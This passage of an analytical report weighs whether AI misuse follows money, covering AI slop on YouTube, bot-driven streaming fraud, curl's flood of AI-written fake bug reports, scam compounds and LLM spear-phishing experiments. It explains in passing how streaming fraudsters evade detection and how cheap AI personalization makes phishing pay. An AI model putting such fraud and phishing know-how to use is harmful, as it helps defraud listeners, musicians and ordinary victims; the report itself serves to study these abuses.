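| Pakistan | $500 | $225 | −$450 |
| Half in each country | $1,750 | $1,475 | $800 |
| United States | $3,000 | $2,725 | $2,050 |

For the creator whose time is worth $5 an hour, American viewers bring in six times as much revenue as Pakistani viewers, but 12 times as much profit, because the costs are the same. The creator breaks even at 275,000 views in Pakistan or about 46,000 in the United States. If the videos got only half as many views, the creator would lose $25 a month with a Pakistani audience and make $1,225 with an American one.

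Creators profit most by living where wages are low and posting for audiences where advertisers pay well, as the Hindi tutorial recommended. If these rates are what advertisers pay, the creator's income would be lower than the table shows, because YouTube keeps a share. The ratio between the countries' revenues would stay the same, but the ratio between the profits would grow.

Better tools raise profit by the largest percentage where views earn the least. If AI cut the work on each video from 90 minutes to 10, the $5-an-hour creator's profit would rise by 89% with viewers in Pakistan, from $225 to $425, but by only 7% with viewers in the United States. Cheaper production should therefore spread slop into languages and countries where it used to earn too little, much as Carlini and colleagues expected cheaper attacks to reach obscure software.

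### Fake listeners for AI music

On YouTube, AI slop needs viewers. On a music service, a fraudster can manufacture the listeners too. Many services divide a fixed pool of royalties according to each track's share of the streams. If the pool is P, real listeners play R streams and a fraudster adds f fake ones, the fraudster receives

$$P \times \frac{f}{R + f}$$

If a streaming service divides a $1 million pool among 200 million real streams, each stream earns half a cent. A fraudster who adds 2 million fake streams collects about $9,900, and everyone else's income falls by about 1%. The service pays out the same amount as before, and few musicians would notice such a small loss.

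AI helps fraudsters avoid suspicion because they can generate thousands of songs and play each a few times, instead of playing one song millions of times from a few accounts. The law firm Venable (2026) describes fraudsters combining mass uploads with bots, impersonation of real artists and artificially short tracks.

The best-known criminal case is that of Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician whom federal prosecutors in New York charged in September 2024. According to the indictment, he collected more than $10 million in royalties by having bots play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. Prosecutors quoted one calculation in which 1,040 fake accounts each played about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per stream, those 661,440 streams were worth about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year. The indictment dates the scheme from 2017, so the payouts were attracting this kind of fraud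 years before services such as Suno made AI music tools widely available.

The Deezer counts combine company statements reported in Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*, ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms*, RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) and Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*.

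| Month | AI-generated tracks a day | Share of all uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% |
| July 2026 | 90,000 | 50% |

Uploads rose ninefold in 18 months. Royalties per stream can't have risen nearly that much, so cheaper and better tools are the more likely cause. Daily uploads were still about 90,000 in October, which may mean growth has slowed.

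Deezer was also removing fraudulent streams from its royalty calculations during this period, but this apparently didn't discourage the uploads. One reason may be that distributors usually send a track to many services at once, so a fraudster who earns nothing on Deezer can still make money elsewhere. The number of tracks Deezer receives therefore probably depends more on what the larger services pay than on what Deezer pays.

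In 2025, 8% of all streams on Deezer were fraudulent, compared with up to 85% of streams of AI tracks. But AI tracks had so few streams that their fraudulent streams made up at most about 2.6% of all streams, or less than a third of the fraudulent ones. Most streaming fraud still used other music, just as most misleading pictures on X were real photographs with false captions.

The figures also allow for some real listeners. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of music streaming users surveyed for Deezer thought they had no fully AI-generated tracks in their playlists, but the company's data showed that 57% of people had at least one. Having a track in a playlist doesn't mean playing it often. But Deezer also leaves AI music out of its recommendations, and has excluded more than 42 million tracks, according to Wendel. Their small share of streams therefore reflects Deezer's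 policy as well as what people like.

### Failed accounts and missing comparisons

Deezer's figures are unusual because the company can count the tracks that nobody plays. Kapwing looked only at channels already in a national top 100, and Krug and Manach chose sites that Google Discover had already promoted. Even among those promoted sites, large audiences were rare. Of the 231 sites that Médiamétrie could measure, 45 had no recorded visit from its panel in ten months, and 87% of the sites with any visitors had fewer than 250,000 a month. Manach's full list had 8,900 sites at the time, most of which had never been among Discover's 1,000 most recommended. The typical site probably earned very little from advertising.

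Failed accounts matter to a forecaster because people decide whether to start based on what they expect to earn. If they hear mainly about people who made $9,000 in a month or $431 from one picture, the volume of slop can keep growing even while most of its makers earn less than their time is worth. A forecast based on actual average earnings would then predict too little slop.

None of these studies compares a platform that pays with a similar one that doesn't, so the abundance of slop on Facebook and YouTube could reflect their size, since people who want attention for its own sake also go where the audience is. A suitable comparison is hard to find because people can also make money through platforms that don't pay them. The spam Pages on Facebook made money on outside websites, and the South Korean channel could earn commissions from a shop. It is easier to study one platform before and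 after it changes what it pays, because most of its audience and the available tools stay the same.

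## What happened when the payments changed

A change in what a platform pays is the best test of whether misuse depends on money. The tools stay the same, so when payments stop, a forecast based on rewards predicts less misuse, while one based on capability alone predicts no change. A payment change is a natural experiment if researchers can compare its effects with what happened where payments stayed the same.

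### What a fair comparison needs

The comparison needs a measurement before the change and another after it, and the same two measurements for a similar group that kept its payments. The effect is the difference between the two changes:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{changed}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{unchanged}}$$

Stopping payments for AI-generated videos can hold down uploads even if they keep rising. Suppose a platform that receives 100,000 of these videos a month stops paying for them, and six months later it receives 120,000. If a similar platform that kept paying went from 100,000 to 180,000 in the same period, stopping payments may have kept out 60,000 videos a month. The second platform's growth is roughly what cheaper tools would have caused on their own.

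This calculation can be wrong if the rule drives people from the first platform to the second. If 20,000 of the second platform's new videos came from people who had left the first, the rule caused part of the second platform's increase, and the real effect on the first platform was only 40,000 videos.

None of the 2026 payment changes came with all four measurements. The best documented is a small change at curl, a software project.

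### The end of curl's rewards

Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. From 2019 the curl project ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders who reported security flaws. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by curl's founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg.

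Language models let people write plausible security reports with almost no effort. In May 2025 somebody reported an attack on curl that relied on a function curl does not contain, and attached the output of a debugging session that never took place. Stenberg thought people were doing this for the money. He noticed that every reporter claimed to have found a critical flaw, though none of the first 477 reports had identified one.

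His suspicion is reasonable, given that curl had paid an average of $1,220 per rewarded flaw by late 2024. If a made-up report had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning that much, it would be worth $1.22 on average to the sender, for a few minutes with a chatbot. Each report occupied three or four curl volunteers for half an hour to three hours each.

Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that the rewards would stop on 31 January. In its official notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the curl project blamed "too strong incentives" to make up problems.

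| Period | Rewards | Volume of reports | Confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Yes | About 6 a month | 15.4% |
| 2025 | Yes | 2 a week by July, 3–4 a week by September | Under 5% |
| February 2026 | No | Well below the earlier rate | Not published |
| March and April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Late October 2026 | No | About 10 a day for several days | Not published |

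The September 2025 rate comes from Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), and the October 2026 rate comes from the 24 October 2026 issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*.

On 4 February 2026 Stenberg wrote that ending the bounty "may not make much difference". In *Daniel's week* of 12 February, he reported that submissions had gone down, but thought it too early to say why. In *curl security moves again*, written shortly before 1 March, he said the flood of submissions had "dried out substantially".

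The reports then came back, and more of them were useful. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) described about twice as many reports as in 2025, almost all written with AI, and said the share confirmed as security flaws had recovered to its earlier level. For every 100 reports curl received in 2025, fewer than five identified a real security flaw, whereas it now received 200, of which about 31 did. Many of the others identified ordinary bugs, which made up about 43% of reports earlier in 2026, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that worthless reports had been "practically gone" since the spring.

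An accurate report isn't misuse, even if nobody asked for it. A forecaster would therefore have been right to predict that worthless reports would disappear along with the rewards, but badly wrong to predict an easier year for curl's volunteers. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the main developers were so overloaded by October that they made all but the most serious reports public, partly in the hope that strangers would help assess them.

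### Why the worthless reports stopped

On the day curl dropped the rewards, it also moved reporting from HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Stenberg suggested that some senders might not have found the new address.

His return to HackerOne on 1 March provides a partial test of whether the platform or the rewards had attracted the worthless reports. curl received a stream of invented flaws through HackerOne in January, when rewards were on offer, but not from March, when they no longer were. The change of platform may explain part of the fall in February, but it can't explain why the worthless reports did not resume after the return.

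Better AI models are harder to rule out as a cause of the improvement. The same lazy request to a chatbot might have produced an invented bug in 2025 and a real one in 2026. When Stenberg asked other projects on the social network Mastodon, more than twenty said they had seen the same rise in good reports, including Firefox, the Linux kernel and the programming language Ruby. They are unlikely to have all just stopped paying, so something other than lost rewards must have improved the reports. But the Internet Bug Bounty, the fund behind curl's rewards, had also paused its payouts by the time of *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026, and other projects may have lost their rewards too.

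The timing gives a little evidence about the cause. Reports fell within two weeks of the bounty's end, which is too soon for better models to be the cause, and better models would not have reduced the number of reports anyway. Most likely, the loss of the reward, and to a lesser extent the move to GitHub, drove away many of the people sending junk in February, and better models then made everyone else's reports worth reading. Nobody knows how much junk would have returned if the models had not improved.

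Data from before the change also complicate the link between payments and reports. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid rewards, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Over four quarters, curl's reports rose sharply, while the other projects' reports stayed flat or fell slightly. At Stenberg's talk, an audience member said reports to a project that had never offered a reward had risen by 600%.

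So a reward was neither necessary nor sufficient to attract a flood of reports, which counts against the prediction that abuse will vary between places roughly in line with what they pay. Stenberg still suspects money is a big part of the explanation, but he leaves open why curl suffered more than other projects. Its fame may have mattered, since a beginner looking for a project to report on is more likely to have heard of curl than of most others.

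Money may also reach the senders indirectly. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article argued that for a mediocre computer science student who wants a well-paid job, a record of AI-assisted contributions is worth far more than the AI costs. If career prospects count as a reward, curl never fully removed the incentive. But defining rewards that broadly would make the thesis hard to test.

### X's rule on war videos

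On 3 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel launched airstrikes on Iran, X changed the rules of its revenue-sharing programme. The programme pays eligible users a share of the advertising revenue from their posts (Free Malaysia Today, *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos*). Anyone who posts an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing that AI made it now loses these payouts for 90 days, and permanently after another violation. 404 Media (2026) noted that the posts can stay up. To find violations, X relies on Community Notes and on traces that AI tools leave in files.

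The rule covers only videos of wars, so it leaves out still images and other events such as elections and earthquakes. It also leaves out older ways of faking a war. For a decade, people had presented the same clips from the video game Arma 3 as footage of each new conflict. The rule also excludes old footage from other wars, and in the CONVEX dataset three-quarters of misleading videos on X were real footage with a false description. A user who wanted to keep earning could go back to such material without risking the 90-day suspension.

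Whether the penalty deters anyone depends on the chance of being caught. An account that normally earns $10 a day would lose $900 in a suspension. If X catches one fake in ten, the expected cost of posting one is $90, so a fake that brings in more than that is still worth posting. A new account with no regular income would lose almost nothing if suspended.

The chance of detection may well be low. In AFP's *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*, Alexios Mantzarlis, who directs a trust and safety programme at Cornell Tech, called the rule a reasonable countermeasure but pointed out that users can strip the traces of AI from a file and that Community Notes are relatively rare. AFP also cites a study in which more than 90% of proposed notes never appeared.

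By mid-March the fakes were still spreading. Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, said that his feeds were "still flooded" and that creators did not seem deterred. One paying subscriber posted an AI video of the Burj Khalifa in flames, ignored a request from X's head of product to label it, and got more than two million views. X did not answer when AFP asked how many accounts had lost their payouts.

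These observations show that the rule didn't end the fakes, but there might have been more without it, since the war was producing new events to fake every day. AFP's researchers also say that a vast number of the people posting AI content are outside the revenue-sharing programme. That limits what the rule can do, but those users could serve as the comparison group in a good experiment. If undisclosed AI war videos fell among paid accounts and not among unpaid ones, the payouts would be the likely reason.

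Only X could make this comparison properly, because outsiders can see from a blue check mark that an account may be eligible for payouts, but not whether it receives them. Even X would have only a few days of war before the rule as a baseline. X has not published such a comparison, and nobody outside the company seems to have measured the rule's effect.

### Losing pay and losing the channel on YouTube

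YouTube has acted against AI slop both by cutting off channels' pay and by deleting channels. When it only stops paying, the owners can keep posting, and whether they continue or quit is evidence of how much the money mattered. If it deletes 16 channels, the number of slop channels falls by 16 whatever their owners wanted, so researchers can learn about motive from the deletion only if they can see whether the owners start again.

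The payment rules date mainly from July 2025, when YouTube moved to stop paying for "inauthentic" content, meaning mass-produced or repetitive videos. Using AI doesn't by itself disqualify a video. Dynamoi's *Is AI music allowed on YouTube*, a commercial guide for musicians, lists music with human creative direction as eligible and fully automated uploads as ineligible. *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* (Southern, 2026) reports that in July 2026 YouTube named three kinds of content that can cost a channel its income, but said it was clarifying its existing rules rather than changing them. *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* (McClure, 2026) reports that AI-generated videos were still welcome in August if they followed the rules.

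Researchers have no single date on which to base a before-and-after comparison, because a clarification changes what creators expect, and perhaps how strictly YouTube enforces its rules, gradually. Kapwing counted slop channels in October 2025, three months after the main rule took effect, so its count can't serve as a baseline. It does show that slop channels were still in the national top 100 lists at that point.

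Later, in January 2026, YouTube terminated 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*). At about $2 per thousand views, the rate in Kapwing's estimates, those views would have earned about $9.4 million. The owners also lost their subscribers and would have to find a new audience. If YouTube had only stopped paying them, they could have kept their subscribers and still earned money from affiliate links, sponsors or lessons.

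YouTube has also used both measures against AI-generated film trailers. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, mentions reports that it had stopped paying various channels that published them, and by the end of 2025 it had shut down some trailer channels. Kotzer (2026), in *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music*, credits early action with keeping such trailers from overwhelming the site. That may be right, but nobody can separate the effect of the lost pay from that of the shutdowns.

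### Music services stop paying

Music services have gone furthest in cutting off AI-generated material, in several different ways.

| Service and date | Pay for fully AI-generated music | Can the music stay? |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer, 2025–2026 | Royalties, except on fraudulent streams | Yes, but Deezer does not recommend it |
| Bandcamp, January 2026 | None | No |
| Tidal, summer 2026 | None | Yes, unless it impersonates an artist or is linked to fraud |
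| Tidal, from 9 December 2026 | None | No |
| YouTube, December 2026 | Advertising revenue only | Yes |

Spotify has mostly treated the problem as spam. It removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in the year to September 2025, and in October 2026 it took more than 50 million out of its recommendations, according to Landymore (2026), in *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs*. In *FIGHTING IMPERSONATION, SPAM, AND DECEPTION*, Spotify attributed the problem to rewards, noting that its annual payouts had grown from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024 and that big payouts "entice bad actors".

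Tidal is the most useful case because it tried withholding royalties before banning wholly AI-generated music. In June 2026 it announced that it would accept AI-generated music but pay no royalties on anything it identified as wholly AI-made. Wholly AI-generated tracks still made up 43% of all tracks delivered to Tidal over 90 days in the autumn, and more than 60% on 6 November, according to Houghton (2026) in *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks*. Robert Andersen, who runs Tidal, concluded that labelling the tracks and withholding royalties was not enough (Giella, 2026, *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*).

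This apparent failure of the theory that abuse follows money is hard to interpret because there is no published figure for Tidal's AI uploads before the change. The share could have been rising or falling. The starting date is also unclear. Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* gives 29 June as the date royalties stopped, while Tidal told 404 Media, for *Tidal says it won't pay royalties for AI generated music*, that royalties were affected from 15 July.

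As with Deezer, the number of AI tracks Tidal receives probably depends more on what larger services pay than on its own royalties. Andersen expects to reject 80,000 to 85,000 AI tracks a day. If those are 43% of deliveries, Tidal receives about 190,000 tracks a day. Deezer receives 90,000 AI tracks a day, which is half of all its uploads, so its total is about 180,000. The two services seem to receive much the same deliveries, although Deezer still pays royalties on genuine plays of AI music. Tidal's AI share is slightly lower than Deezer's, but the services use different detectors and the figures cover different months.

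Most of the AI-generated tracks on Tidal had no income to lose. Of the 27 million in its catalogue, 96% had no plays in three months, so the new rule could have cost money only to the owners of the remaining million or so. People may keep uploading because they hope for a hit on some service, or because their distributor charges nothing extra to include Tidal.

A fair test would need a service large enough for uploaders to notice the loss, and YouTube may provide that test. On 4 December 2026, YouTube said it was excluding fully AI-generated tracks from music subscription revenue. *YouTube is cutting off AI music from subscription revenue* (Campbell, 2026) stresses that the company is not banning the music, and Kotzer reports that the tracks will still qualify for ordinary advertising revenue if they meet the usual originality rules.

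The split makes commercial sense. Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* points out that AI tracks take subscription money from other musicians. An advertisement beside an AI-generated video, however, brings in new money, and YouTube keeps part of it. A platform is therefore more likely to cut off slop that competes with its partners than slop that earns it money. A forecaster can use this to guess which payments will end next.

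YouTube's change is still rolling out and Tidal's ban takes effect on 9 December, so it is too early for results from either. Even later, Tidal's ban will provide little evidence about motive, because Tidal will reject the tracks however much their makers want to upload them. If YouTube's subscription money was a major attraction, AI uploads should slow on every service that the same distributors supply. If the makers only want some income from YouTube, more of them should turn their songs into videos with advertisements.

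### Where the abuse went

There is little evidence of displacement after these changes, though one would expect some because spammers who lost one merchant account often found another bank. AI slop appeared in curl's new inbox within two weeks of its move to GitHub, but the target was still curl. In January, Stenberg had said that AI-generated pull requests (proposed code changes) were not a problem for curl. By October they were rising so steeply that curl limited each contributor to two at a time. Some people who used to invent flaws may have switched to proposing changes, but eight months is a long delay, and the spread of AI coding tools in the meantime could also explain the increase.

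No one appears to have traced the owners of YouTube's terminated channels, or checked whether X's war fakes moved to other platforms that pay for views. For music, counting uploads could miss the displacement entirely, because a track that already goes to every service doesn't need to move when one of them stops paying. A fraudster would instead redirect the bots that pose as listeners to services that still pay. A rise in fake streams on those services would be better evidence of displacement than a rise in uploads.

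### Creators who lose out by mistake

Cutting off payments also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. Constantin reports that "faceless" YouTubers, who make their own videos but never appear on camera, complain that YouTube's recommendations now favour presenters who show their faces. They also worry about a new survey that asks viewers to rate how much a video feels like AI slop. Kotzer points to a man with ALS, a disease that paralyses the muscles, who speaks with an AI-generated voice. YouTube stopped paying him, then apologized and restored his income.

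Even a very accurate detector makes many mistakes in a large catalogue. Tidal's supplier, Ircam Amplify, claims a false-positive rate below 0.02%. If 27 million AI tracks are 6.3% of Tidal's catalogue, the other tracks number about 400 million, and an error rate of 0.02% would wrongly flag some 80,000 of them. That is only about one wrongly flagged track for every 340 AI tracks, and Tidal says it will leave alone any music that people made with AI as an aid. But the harm from each mistake depends on the penalty. When Tidal only withheld royalties, a musician it had misjudged could still reach listeners and build a following while disputing the decision, but deletion takes away the listeners as well as the royalties.

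When curl ended its bounty, honest researchers lost their rewards too. The bounty had paid 27 people by late 2024, including Harry Sintonen, who had earned $29,620 for 25 reports. In 2025 Stenberg worried that ending the payments would drive away such skilled researchers. Curl still confirmed more flaws in 2026 than before, so any loss of expertise has not reduced the total. However, AI-assisted reports could be masking such a loss.

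## How fraud businesses take up AI

Fraudsters take their money from victims, so platforms can't cut off their income by refusing to pay them, as they can with the makers of AI slop. A fraud business has to find people with money, win their trust, take a payment and launder it. It earns nothing if any of these stages fails, so AI should add most to profits where it eases the stage that limits the others.

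### Cheap labour in the scam compounds

Some very large fraud businesses operate from guarded compounds in South-East Asia. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR), draws on interviews with 19 survivors and cites an estimate that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in scam operations. Recruiters deceived most of them about the job or the conditions. Survivors described working more than 16 hours a day and seeing gangs torture people who missed their targets. Some compounds cover over 500 acres and have supermarkets and casinos.

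OHCHR also cites an estimate that the scam industry in the Mekong region, which includes Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, is worth $43.8 billion a year, or about $146,000 for each of 300,000 workers. This figure is rough because the two estimates come from different sources and don't cover quite the same area. But it is close to the $133,000 a year that one gang demanded from a Bangladeshi man, who had to sign a contract to make $200,000 in profit over 18 months.

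Workers see little of this money, and none of those OHCHR interviewed received the full salary recruiters had promised. Suppose a worker costs a gang $10,000 a year and brings in $146,000. A free chatbot that did the job equally well would raise the gang's profit by only 7%, from $136,000 to $146,000. If the chatbot brought in 10% less than the worker, profit would fall to about $131,000. A free tool that helped the worker bring in 10% more would raise profit to about $151,000, so the gang would do better to give its workers AI than to replace them with it. Chatbots become the better choice if the gang has more potential victims than its workers can talk to, because it can run as many copies of a chatbot as it needs.

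### What the gangs use AI for

The reported uses of AI mostly fit this picture of a tool for workers. According to OHCHR, gangs use it to write scripts in many languages, choose targets, impersonate people with deepfakes and help launder money, but many scams still need a person to deal with the victim. Interpol officials quoted in Bloomberg's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims* (2026) said that cheap AI tools let the gangs approach more people quickly.

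Gangs also use AI to find more workers. OHCHR describes models that search social media for people in financial difficulty, whom recruiters then approach with false job offers. McPherson, reporting for Reuters in July 2026 on an assessment by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), says recruitment advertisements sought speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Swedish and other European languages. Language models can already translate between all of these, so the gangs may want speakers for more than fluent text, such as handling phone and video calls or knowing how a Polish bank works. UNODC expects the gangs to adopt AI agents that find and deceive victims with less human help.

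| Stage | What AI makes cheaper | What stays scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Finding victims | Research on targets, fluent messages | Space in inboxes and social media feeds |
| Winning trust | Translation, scripts, imitated faces and voices | Workers who can keep up a long deception |
| Taking payment | Fake websites and documents | Victims with savings, and payments that banks can't reverse |
| Laundering | Unclear, though gangs reportedly use AI | Bank accounts, brokers and corrupt officials |

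Laundering is the part of the business that depends least on writing or talking well. OHCHR says the money typically passes through the bank accounts of mules, becomes cryptocurrency, moves between digital wallets and returns to the banking system through brokers. Some compounds force their workers to open the accounts, while others can buy the service. By April 2025, Huione Guarantee, an online marketplace for laundering and fraud tools, had handled over $24 billion in transactions, according to OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists. A chatbot also can't supply a corrupt official who warns of a police raid, and UNODC calls corruption the "primary enabler" of this kind of crime.

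Governments have targeted the gangs' money as well as their compounds. In October 2025 the United States seized bitcoins worth $14 billion, about a third of the Mekong fraud industry's estimated annual revenue, in a case against the Prince Holding Group in Cambodia. McPherson reports that police pressure has pushed gangs from Myanmar and Laos to East Timor, Pacific islands and parts of Africa without breaking them up. AI may have made such moves easier, since a gang that needs fewer skilled people loses less when it has to start again.

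UNODC (2024) estimated total fraud losses for 2023 at $18–37 billion. UNODC's estimate for 2025 was $88.3–114.1 billion across East Asia, South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand. The two estimates may differ in coverage and methods, so the increase doesn't measure growth in losses, let alone growth due to AI.

### Phishing experiments from 2024 to 2026

Experiments can isolate the effect of AI better than crime figures can, at least at the start of a fraud. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular person, on 101 people. The participants were recruited mostly through universities and told to expect targeted marketing emails. The researchers' tool searched the web for information about each person, then wrote a profile and an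 email to match. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%.

Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click the link. The rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked. Each group had about 25 people, so one click changed a rate by about four percentage points, and the small differences between the last three rates are not meaningful.

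The comparison with experts was also less demanding than it sounds. The experts wrote one email, an invitation to join a research project, and sent it to everyone in their group. This email did as well as the AI's individual emails because students and researchers have similar interests. Heiding and colleagues doubt that one email would work as well on a more varied audience.

The researchers found a much clearer difference in cost. Researching and writing emails to four people by hand took them about 34 minutes per email, while the AI did the same work for roughly four cents. From such figures, they calculated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable with large audiences, once the attacker had recovered the cost of building the tool. Nobody in the experiment lost money, and the estimate depends on assumptions about how many clicks end in a loss, though CivAI repeats it as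 a sign of a revolution in phishing.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version published in June, gives the same click rates as the earlier version, so it isn't evidence about newer models. The important new result comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), a test on 7,700 people. Its system started with only an email address, whereas Heiding's participants had stated their university and field. The security company Phishing Tackle reports that personalized messages had nearly triple the click rate of generic ones and cost about three cents each.

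In Heiding's experiment, the AI emails got 4.5 times as many clicks as the generic ones. The advantage was smaller in the later, larger study, but the participants and the generic emails were different, so the drop doesn't show that AI became worse at deception. The larger study is a better guide to what an attacker could expect from a long list of addresses.

A survey of 180 American workers in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) found a more modest effect. With each added level of personalization, the odds that people said they would click rose 28%, which would turn a 20% chance into about 24%. People may not act as they say they would when they receive a real email. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people how suspicious different emails seemed, because testing real attacks on individuals raises serious ethical concerns. For the same reason, researchers can't measure whether participants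 who click would go on to lose money.

### When a personal message pays

The experiments make it possible to work out who might be worth a personal message. Suppose personalization produces two extra victims for every 10,000 emails. The table shows how much the fraudster would have to keep from each extra victim to cover the cost of personalizing. The hourly wages and the number of extra victims are invented, and the 34 minutes and the four cents come from Heiding and colleagues.

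| Who personalizes the email | Cost per email | Break-even gain per extra victim |
|---|---|---|
| A person paid $20 an hour | $11.33 | about $57,000 |
| A person paid $2 an hour | $1.13 | about $5,700 |
| AI | $0.04 | $200 |

When a fraudster's labour costs $20 an hour, only wealthy people and companies are worth targeting, but AI might make it profitable to target almost anyone with a bank account. Carlini and colleagues predicted a similar change for software, with AI making it profitable to attack the long tail of less widely used programs. Forced labour had already made poorer victims profitable for scam compounds, so they gain less from AI than a lone fraudster in a rich country does.

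When a single target is worth a fortune, the cost of labour hardly affects the decision to try. Suppose 50 people, each paid $200,000 a year, spend six months on a plan to steal $1 billion from a company. Their work costs $5 million, so the plan is worth attempting if it has at least a 1 in 200 chance of success, provided the thieves can launder the money. Using AI to cut the labour cost by 90% would change the decision only for some plans with a smaller chance than that.

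AI is still far too expensive for the cheapest kinds of spam. Personalizing a million emails at three cents each would cost $30,000. Even if personalization had tripled the Storm campaign's sales, its revenue would have risen to only about $24 per million emails.

Email filters could also raise AI's break-even figure. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It recognized 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. If email providers blocked that share of every kind of phishing, the fraudster would have to send about 36 emails for each one that arrived, and the break-even figure would rise from $200 to about $7,300. But 18 legitimate emails are too few to show that such a filter would rarely block legitimate email, and attackers would rewrite their messages to get past it.

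### Official losses and the AI label

Reported fraud is rising quickly in the United States. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* attributes $17.7 billion of these losses to fraud. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, counted about $16 billion in fraud losses, up about 25%. The FTC also collects reports from other agencies, so the two totals overlap and adding them would count some losses twice.

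The FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, about 2% of all complaints. They accounted for $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total. The AI label is an optional description that people can add after choosing a type of crime, and the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, uses it only for tracking.

The count could be too low because victims often don't know that the fraudster used AI. It could also be too high, since a complaint may mention AI only because the fraudster advertised an AI trading program that didn't exist. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if all the AI-labelled losses were new and would not have happened without AI, they would explain only a fifth of the increase.

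Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams* (2026) cites $11.4 billion in reported losses involving cryptocurrency, 13 times the amount labelled as AI. The comparison favours cryptocurrency, because victims know how they paid but may not know whether AI was used. Still, over half of all reported losses involved cryptocurrency, which helps with payment and laundering, the stages where AI seems to help least.

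Most victims never report a fraud, so estimates of total losses vary widely. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* reports that law enforcement believes only 2–6.7% of victims come forward, and it cites an FTC estimate of $196 billion in losses in a single year. The Consumer Federation put 2025 losses at $148 billion for online fraud and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, each about seven times what the FBI recorded. Multiplying the FBI's counts by seven doesn't make them more reliable, and it assumes that victims of AI fraud report it about as often as other fraud victims do.

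### What Meta earned from scam advertisements

Fraudsters can also buy access to victims. In 2025, scams that reached people through social media accounted for more of the total losses reported to the FTC than those using any other contact method, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. In November 2025, Reuters published an investigation of what Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, knew about its part in selling such access. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the prize-winning articles.

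In internal documents from late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It estimated that every day it showed users 15 billion scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud, which earned it about $7 billion a year. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. If it suspected fraud but was less certain, it charged the advertiser more, which it called a "penalty bid".

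Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million such advertisements in 2025.

A penalty bid works like a tax on fraud, and it deters the scams that earn least per click. Suppose a click costs 50 cents. A fake shop that takes $60 from one visitor in 100 earns 60 cents per click, for a profit of 10 cents. An investment scam that takes $10,000 from one visitor in 2,000 earns $5 per click, for a profit of $4.50. If Meta doubles the price, the fake shop loses 40 cents per click and stops advertising. The investment scam still makes $4 and can outbid most honest businesses for the same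 viewers. Stone said that in tests the policy reduced scam reports and slightly reduced advertising revenue.

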